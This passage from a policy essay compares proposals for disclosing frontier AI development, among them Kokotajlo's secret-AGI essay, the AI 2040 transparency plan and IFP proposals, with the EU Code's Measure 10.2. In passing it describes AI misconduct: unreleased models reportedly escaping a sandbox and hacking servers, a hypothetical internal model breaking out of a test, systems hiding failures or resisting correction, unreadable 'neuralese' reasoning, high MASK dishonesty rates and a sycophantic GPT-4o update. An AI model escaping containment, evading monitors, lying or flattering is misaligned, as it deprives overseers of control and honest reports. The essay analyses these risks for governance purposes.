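- As AI spreads through the economy and government, people have a democratic right to know what goals it is trained to pursue. Ball and Kokotajlo considered this the most important reason.

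Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted frontier companies to publish their safety cases. In a safety case, a company would explain how its models will pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles, or at least why they won't cause a catastrophe. The proposal covers models in internal use, so a company could not wait until release to publish. It could redact the public version to protect intellectual property. No regulator would have to approve a safety case, but Ball and Kokotajlo wanted scientists and the public to evaluate the reasoning and send the company feedback.

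The last measure would protect employees who blow the whistle on violations of the law or extreme risks. It is meant to hold companies to the law and to their own commitments. The two authors disagreed about SB 1047 as a whole, but both thought its final whistleblower protections were close to ideal and suggested starting from that text. The other three measures depend partly on this one, because if a company fails to announce a new capability, only its own staff are likely to notice.

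### The argument against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo asked for considerably more in 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay he had kept in draft for a year. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to try to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown, and because fewer people would need to know about it once AI did most of the research.

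Kokotajlo does expect such a company to tell the White House, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. But the president could not evaluate a safety case personally, and any outside expert the White House consulted might leak the project. So in his view, telling the government in private does not solve the problem, because it adds only a few people, who soon have their own reasons to keep the secret.

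The essay's safety argument starts from how few people would be involved. A few dozen would have to find out whether the system has the goals its developers intended, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Developers notice and fix most alignment failures, so these do little harm. Kokotajlo is concerned about failures that lead a system to hide what has gone wrong or resist correction. Once a system is more capable than people and has wide access to computers, one such failure could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried development to produce at least a few. He therefore thinks secrecy would most likely produce a superhuman system that is misaligned but that the people in charge believe is safe.

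Openness would prevent this only if outsiders could detect a failure that insiders had missed. Kokotajlo admits that researchers cannot yet reliably measure a model's goals, even after training. With the methods available when he wrote, thousands of extra researchers might miss the same failure. But they might also invent better methods, and he lists faster progress in alignment research among the benefits of openness.

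Kokotajlo's ethical argument is about power, and it holds even if the alignment work succeeds. The same small group would then control a system that could help them take over the US government. They might also abuse it in less dramatic ways. For instance, leaders who feared going on trial for reckless decisions could ask their AI how to avoid prosecution. Kokotajlo used to believe the best protection was for well-meaning people to build AGI first, but he now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

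He also used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race between companies and countries. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and the Chinese government would find out regardless of what the American public was told. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since it was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

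Kokotajlo does not want companies to publish model weights, because terrorists could then use the models. He proposes something between that and secrecy:

- Chief executives would declare that training AGI in secret, if it is possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once a company's models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, it would publish its best internal results on all the capability measures of interest.
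- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally, so that they could look for faults and do alignment research.
- The company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite public comment. Employees could criticise it on social media without clearing their posts with the company.

Companies could commit to the reporting and access measures voluntarily, or the government could impose them through regulation or executive orders. Kokotajlo also endorses the four proposals he wrote with Ball in 2024. Access to the models is the main addition to those proposals, which would still have left outsiders dependent on a company's description of a hidden model. If 10,000 researchers could use the model, they could check that description.

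He is more confident in the argument than in this list. He concedes that malicious people would learn some things sooner, but thinks the benefits outweigh that risk. One benefit he cites is 10 to 1,000 times as much "brainpower" for analysing safety cases and testing models. He gives no calculation for that range, and the upper end looks optimistic, since most of the new readers would know less about the models than the staff who built them.

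### Total research transparency in Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander calls the plan a "wish list" in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

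According to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the scenario, countries in the plan first declare how much computing infrastructure they have and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the group calls total research transparency. The public can then see nearly everything that a company's own AI researchers can see.

A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains how this would work. Companies would train models and run experiments only in research data centres. They would serve customers from other data centres, which could run approved models but not train new ones. Technology companies would still own both kinds. Auditors and monitoring devices from the US and Chinese governments would make sure that each company recorded everything it did in the research centres.

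Those records would go into two databases. One would hold code, prompts, the models' written reasoning and most other information, and anyone could request material from it. Anything that left the data centre would also go into a free public archive. The other database would hold what must stay secret: model weights, the models' internal computations, some of the training data and some training settings. No human, including the company's own staff, could look at these directly.

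Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research centres and work there with the same access as company researchers. They could test a partly trained model, monitor its training, or have an AI search the records and report on them.

To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second and auctions the capacity. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is a file of about three terabytes, and Chinese spies copy it out in less than two hours. At one megabyte per second, that would take about 35 days, even if the thief bought all the capacity, and a copy of everything sent would appear in the public archive. A 100-megabyte collection of code would take less than two minutes. The limit would therefore seriously hinder the theft of a model but hardly delay the publication of algorithms.

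Customers would keep more privacy than developers. For ordinary uses, such as chatbots or legal work, companies could run models without storing the conversations, but only if those models were somewhat behind the frontier. Companies would have to record riskier work, such as building robots or research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. Guards would carry those records to the research centres, where safety researchers could study them.

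The group also considered less open systems. In one, researchers would work inside a secure area and the public would see only redacted reports from auditors. A stricter version would bar researchers and auditors from leaving or sending any information out. The group very roughly estimated that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% with redacted reports and 14% under the strictest system. It stressed that its members are not security experts.

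The group still chose the system with the most leaks, because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret AI projects. If the evidence stays private, the only fully informed experts officials can consult work for the companies those officials regulate. Publication would let anyone point out a mistake in a safety case. The group's second reason is that openness makes power harder to abuse. For example, a company or government that secretly trained a model to favour its own interests would leave a public record of it.

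Openness would also change what companies find profitable. The supplement's example is "neuralese", a way for models to reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. Today a company might develop neuralese to get ahead, or because it fears that a rival will. If every competitor could see and copy the technique immediately, a company would gain little from making its models harder to monitor.

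That argument works only if all the leading developers follow the same rule, which is one reason the plan depends on a deal between the United States and China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists total research transparency as one of the deal's four principles. Another is a ban on letting automated AI research drive a rapid jump in capabilities. Open records help each country check that the other is obeying the ban, and limits on new algorithms reduce the harm when algorithms leak. If only the United States adopted the system, it would reveal its companies' research and learn nothing about China's. Even with a deal, the group expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose it.

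### What applies now and who signed it

The group does not ask individual companies to adopt total research transparency today. Plan A also has an "incremental AI policy wishlist" for the near future, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a mostly critical post. One item is to limit the gap between the models a company's employees use and those available to everyone else. A company could do this by releasing models sooner or waiting longer to use them internally. Either would shorten the period that worries Kokotajlo, without requiring the company to publish a report.

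Some of the group's near-term ideas would give information to governments rather than the public. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the group's blog, Marsh proposed a joint committee of Congress that could demand confidential information from AI companies. He also suggested that the United States and China begin with a modest agreement to be open with each other about AI progress and to verify what happens in each other's large data centres. The post is not the group's official position, though most of its employees tentatively agreed with it.

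| Text | Signed by | What it asks for | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on four proposals, 2024 | Kokotajlo and Ball | Announcements of major new capabilities, documents on intended behaviour, redacted safety cases, whistleblower protection | Now |
| Essay on secret training, 2025 | Kokotajlo | A promise not to train AGI in secret, internal test results, outside access to internal models, a public safety case | Now, but test results only after models reach a set score |
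| Guest post on US policy, 2025 | Marsh | A committee of Congress, mutual openness between the United States and China | Within two or three years |
| Policy wishlist in Plan A, 2026 | AI Futures Project | A smaller gap between internal and public models | Soon |
| Transparency supplement to Plan A, 2026 | AI Futures Project | Publication of nearly all frontier AI research, but not model weights | Only under a deal between the United States and China |

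Kokotajlo is therefore the only *AI 2027* author who signed the two texts that make detailed requests about what companies should do now. He has also defended Plan A under his own name, in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

The 2024 article, Kokotajlo's essay and the transparency supplement are mainly about American companies and what the US government, alone or together with China, should require of them. None of the three mentions the EU Code, whose first draft appeared a month after the 2024 article.

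## The Code and the fuller disclosure compared

Kokotajlo's requests differ from Measure 10.2 mostly in timing. The Code requires a company to publish a summary of a model's risks only once the model is on the market, and only if publication is necessary. Kokotajlo wants the public to learn about a model while only the company is using it. Signatories publish much more than Measure 10.2 requires, but nearly always when they launch a product.

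The table compares the three. Plan A has its own column because the AI Futures Project proposes it only as part of a deal between the United States and China.

| | Measure 10.2 | What signatories do | Kokotajlo's requests to companies, 2024 and 2025 | Plan A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers disclosure | Publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Usually a product launch; for frameworks, a revision or a legal deadline | The company first observes a major new capability, or its models reach a set test score | Nothing in particular, because recording is continuous |
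| Who decides | The company, though the AI Office can question the decision | The company, within the limits of California's law | The company, guided by its own safety plan, unless a law sets the rule | The governments that sign the deal |
| Models covered | Models with systemic risk on the EU market, except similarly safe or safer ones | Mostly new flagships and model families | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Every model in a research data centre |
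| What the company shows | Results and safeguards in outline; for Frameworks, no stated minimum | Frameworks, system cards and sometimes long risk reports | New capabilities, test results, intended behaviour and a safety case | Nearly everything its own researchers can see |
| When | No deadline | On launch day or some weeks later | When it observes the capability, and throughout internal use | Almost immediately |
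| What it may remove | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Whatever it chooses, but California requires an explanation for redactions in the documents its law covers | Methods and other intellectual property; model weights | Model weights, the models' internal computations, some training data and settings |
| Who sees it | The public; the AI Office has the full documents | The same | The public, and at least 10,000 researchers with access to the models | The public and both governments |

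In every column but the last, the company makes the first decision about what the public needs to know. This is true even of the 2024 proposal to announce major new capabilities, because the company defines "major" in its safety plan.

### A model that stays inside the company

Suppose a Californian company that has signed the Code releases a flagship model on 1 November and finishes training its next one on 1 January. The new model is much better at AI research than anything on the market. The company gives it to its own researchers but doesn't release it until 1 July. In March the new model escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's servers.

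No company is known to have done exactly this, but the escape has a precedent. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the unreleased OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 worked together to escape their sandbox and also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

The AI Office would have some information before July. The Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once the company knows that it will. The notice would show that the model exists, but not what the company does with it. The November Model Report on the old flagship should be more useful, because it outlines how the company expects more advanced models to differ from current ones and whether it will use other AI models in its development work. This is only a forecast, and the Code's recitals treat such plans as subject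 to change. An update to the report would be due in May, unless the old flagship had stayed the same.

The break-in is the most likely reason the AI Office would be told more. Under Measure 9.3, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Commitment 9 covers the "entire model lifecycle", but a company could still argue that the Act, and therefore the Code, does not apply to a model it has not released.

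| Date | AI Office, under the Code | Public, under the Code | Public, under Kokotajlo's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: internal use begins | At most a notice that the model exists | Nothing | News of the capability, a safety case, and access for outside researchers |
| March: the break-in | An incident report within five days, if the duty applies before release | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | An updated safety case, which employees can criticise openly |
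| May: old flagship's update | Perhaps a revised outline of development plans | Perhaps a summary of the update, without the plans | Current internal test results, if the models have reached the set score |
| July: release | The Model Report, or an interim version with the rest about three weeks later | A summary if necessary, with no deadline | Updates to what is already public |

In July, the AI Office would learn from the Model Report that the company had used the model to develop other models. By then, those models would be six months further into development. If the company never released the model, it would not have to submit a Model Report on it.

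The public might not learn about the six months of internal use even in July, because a summary does not have to cover past use. In practice, the company would probably publish a system card on launch day, and some system cards have a section on internal deployment. Large developers regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use, so that office would probably know before the EU AI Office did.

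If the company were OpenAI, its published framework would not change this much. The framework covers the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internally used models only in some cases, where the danger is that the model gets around oversight. The March escape fits that description. It is less clear that the framework would cover an employee using the model to design a pathogen, because OpenAI doesn't specify which internal cases count. OpenAI approves internal use only if the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody would at least have to make that judgement in January. But it promises to publish details of its assessments when a model launches.

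Under Plan A, outsiders could have watched the training in the previous year. The main objection to the plan is that every rival could have watched it too.

### What recital 97 covers

Whether the company has any duties to the EU between January and June depends partly on recital 97 of the AI Act, although a recital creates no duties of its own.

Under Recital 97, the obligations for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, which includes building it into a product. They do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. However, the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. It then makes another exception for models that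 a company uses before release only for research, development and prototyping.

The company in the example would rely on that last exception, because AI research counts as research. The AI Office could reply that the exception is meant for work on an unfinished model, and that this one was finished in January and had been in use since. The text gives this reply only modest support. The word "sole" would help the Office more. If the company's engineers also used the model to repair its paid chatbot, research would no longer be the model's only purpose, and the work might also be essential to a product.

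The company seems to have the better case when a model is used only for AI research. Its case weakens as it uses the model in more parts of the business, which one would expect with a very capable model over six months.

A signatory has nevertheless accepted some duties that begin earlier. Signatories recognise in the first recital of the Safety and Security chapter that they should assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. Commitment 4 also has them decide whether to keep using a model, as well as whether to sell it. So the company should have assessed its model in January and kept a record of the decision, which the AI Office could request if it knew to ask.

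### Whether outsiders find errors

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* makes the usual case for publication, that outside experts can spot mistakes in safety testing that even a well-meaning company would miss. Its example is an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's tests failed to catch this, and outsiders "might have spotted" it, though there is no way to check.

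SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain biological requests, which is firmer evidence that outsiders find real faults. But SecureBio found this through private access to the model, before the system card came out, so the finding is a stronger argument for outside testing than for publishing documents.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* provides better evidence for publication. It draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cyber capability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard.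 It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work by themselves for long periods. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording, and there was no independent body to settle the matter.

The same month, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first replied that the older evaluations still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. The change came to light through a benchmark score that Google had published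 to advertise the product.

Both disputes began because a company had published a promise and something to compare it with, and both ended without visible consequences for the company.

### xAI's honesty threshold

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment of a system conditional on a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Testers give the model a reason to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and compare the answers. The rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Grok 4, then xAI's flagship, had a rate of 43%, which is within the limit.

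Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, higher than Grok 4's. xAI suggested that safety training might be partly responsible, since it teaches the model to answer any query that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited. The company said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. The card does not mention the threshold.

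The threshold had no exception for coding models. Earlier in the same card, xAI says it ran most of its Grok 4 tests on the model because customers can use it for general chat. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own than in a chatbot.

Measure 10.2 would not have required xAI to publish either number. xAI also wrote in the card that the model "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". That sentence, plus a line or two on safeguards, might have been enough for a lawful summary, and nobody outside xAI could then have known that the model had failed the company's own test.

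It is harder to show that publication made xAI keep its commitment. The company released the model anyway, and in December xAI (2025) repeated the same threshold in a new framework. Its later models' dishonesty rates mostly stayed below 50%, sometimes only just. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists 47% for that model, but 63% with reasoning switched off. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. (She calls this an honesty rate but must mean dishonesty, since she places it just under the limit.) By April 2026, Grok 4.20 scored 27% on a modified version of the test, and xAI thought the drop might be due to the model following instructions better. Public criticism may have helped too, but these documents don't show that it did.

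The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer names the MASK threshold or any other numerical limit. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not describe the tiers. This version follows the EU Code much more closely than the earlier ones, covering all four specified risks and citing the Safety and Security chapter in its footnotes. xAI's framework therefore became harder for outsiders to check as it moved closer to the Code. The Code requires measurable tiers in the full Framework, and the AI Office may well have them.

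xAI could have had a good reason to drop the number. The author of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post from 2025, had objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A threshold can be easy to check and still measure the wrong thing. But the remedy for that is a better threshold, and xAI has published none. It does still report results: in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, there is a section on a version of the test called MASK-Rectified. Readers can follow the score but no longer know which score would stop a release.

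### What publication could cost

Companies most often object that disclosure helps competitors. Announcing only that a capability exists, as Kokotajlo and Ball proposed, would keep the method secret, but rivals would still learn that the capability is achievable, which would help them raise money to develop it. If only careful companies published, their careless competitors would benefit.

IFP considers these concerns manageable. It expects that most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical facts, such as how capability grows with computing power, so publishing them would change little. It also notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training in detail in 2020. IFP accepts that secrecy may be better for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet have. This exception is large, because it would probably cover a model that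 has just learned to automate AI research.

Total research transparency would have far greater downsides. A METR employee who supports the idea concedes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it would eliminate nearly all of the companies' intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China.

The kind of information companies already publish about their safeguards poses less risk than it might seem. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in one test, and that attackers hijacked it in 33% of attempts in another. An attacker learns from these figures that trying is worthwhile, but not which prompts would work. xAI's 2025 frameworks even list the stages of making a biological weapon at which its filters apply. Where a detail would help an attacker, the company can fix the fault before publishing it, which is roughly the order followed with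 SecureBio's findings.

Trade secrets are harder to handle, because outsiders can't tell whether a claimed secret is real or just a convenient reason to withhold information. Measure 10.2 lets a company remove commercial information without showing where it did so. California's rule, which requires the company to describe what it removed and why, adds little work and would make abuse easier to notice.

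The best-supported objection is that publicity makes companies less frank. METR ran into this when it prepared a public report on the risk of losing control of AI, with the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR's contacts passed their answers up the chain at their companies, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received "a Very Official Response". The disappearance of xAI's threshold fits the same pattern, since a company can't publicly miss a number it hasn't published.

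Some of this pressure would exist without publication. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. That pressure comes from attaching an unwelcome consequence to a finding, and a confidential report to a regulator with the power to fine can have the same effect.

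The Code provides for two documents, a full one for the AI Office and a short one for everyone else. This protects candour reasonably well, but the public can't tell whether the short version is a fair account of the full one. The AI Office could compare them, but its role under the Code does not include vouching for summaries.

### Whether the AI Office is enough

If a competent regulator reads every Model Report in full, the public may not need to. The AI Office gets test results, randomly chosen transcripts and development plans that no company would publish, and it can demand more. It is better placed than METR was, because a signatory has to describe its training method to the AI Office without being asked. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, because it had to show that each of its questions was plainly relevant to misalignment.

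The Office may not have enough people to use all this. In the July 2025 statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter praised the staff but wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had found that urgent deadlines took up everyone's time, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They also warned that normal Commission pay and hiring would send the best candidates to places like the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office may have improved since then.

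Experts think better when they can talk to each other, so confidentiality is another difficulty that more staff would not remove. For months only a small group at METR could see and discuss what the companies had sent. One employee who tested a company's systems from the inside had to hide what he knew in meetings with his own manager for three weeks. Once METR could consult more people, Planned Obsolescence reports, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. The post gives no examples, and its author favours openness. But officials at the AI Office face similar limits, and they can't post a puzzling result online to see whether anyone recognises it.

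Even so, a regulator, unlike readers, can compel a company to act. Everyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded xAI's limit, but nobody could do anything about it, including the AI Office, which had no enforcement powers at the time. If the same thing happened today with a model that carries systemic risk, the Office could demand an explanation.

### Proposals in between

Several proposals would give the public more than Measure 10.2 does without opening the laboratories. The most detailed is IFP's, which concerns the automation of AI research and so bears directly on the invented company. It wants companies to publish, among other things:

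- how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell;
- which research tasks they hand to AI, and how often a person reviews the work;
- how they divide computing power between experiments that people design and experiments that AI designs;
- how fast their models are improving, and why.

With the first of these figures, the public would have known by spring that the company had something much stronger in-house. But IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe a model's intended behaviour. Some incident reports would go only to the government. For other disclosures, IFP hopes employees and industry bodies will persuade companies to become more open again. That seems optimistic, because the competition that made them less open is now stronger.

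IFP also lists bills in Congress that would cover models in internal use. One, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require reports about an internal model that has shown it can materially speed up AI research without prompting. The invented model might qualify in January, but those reports would go to the government too.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy to address a different gap. She wants the next revision of the Code to include a list, kept by the AI Office, of the points at which a developer has to make and explain a judgement that science can't settle. For instance, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities, the model sometimes refused the task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task but was unwilling. This errs on the side of overstating the danger, and another company might do the opposite. OpenAI also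 found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment.

Both choices were already public, but a reader had to find them in a long system card and realise that they were choices. A common list would let readers see that one company counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, which currently makes their scores misleading to compare. The list would be less useful for an internal model, unless it also covered the decision to start using the model.

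METR is working on a third approach, in which outside assessors work inside the companies and publish what they can. Gallagher doubts that auditing is enough while companies write the rules they are audited against. She would prefer standards from an independent body under government supervision, as in financial accounting. Her point also applies to the Code, since even a perfectly honest summary does not make a weak Framework stronger.

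### Disagreements about facts and about trust

Some of the dispute is about facts that nobody has measured well. One is how much a rival would gain from learning that a capability exists. Even the AI Futures Project has only a very rough estimate of how much would leak under total transparency. Another is whether internal models are pulling far ahead of public ones, which IFP's first figure would settle. A third is how often a summary leaves out something that would have changed a reader's mind. The AI Office could find this out, because it holds the full reports and can read the public versions.

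Better evidence could change people's views on these points. Kokotajlo's case for early disclosure would be much less urgent if companies' internal models turned out to be only a few weeks ahead. If China already had most of the supposed secrets, the case against early disclosure would also be much weaker.

Evidence would not settle other parts of the dispute. Under Measure 10.2, a company judges whether the public needs to know about the risks of its own product, and a regulator checks that judgment. People who trust the AI Office will find that reasonable. Kokotajlo would object even if the Office caught every technical error, because he also worries that a few executives and officials would control something very powerful without anyone else knowing. His opponents, in turn, have trouble trusting his 10,000 researchers, some of whom might work for a rival or a hostile government.

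In the invented case, everyone might agree in July that the assessment was sound and that the break-in did no lasting harm, but still disagree about whether the company was entitled to keep the model to itself for six months without telling anyone.
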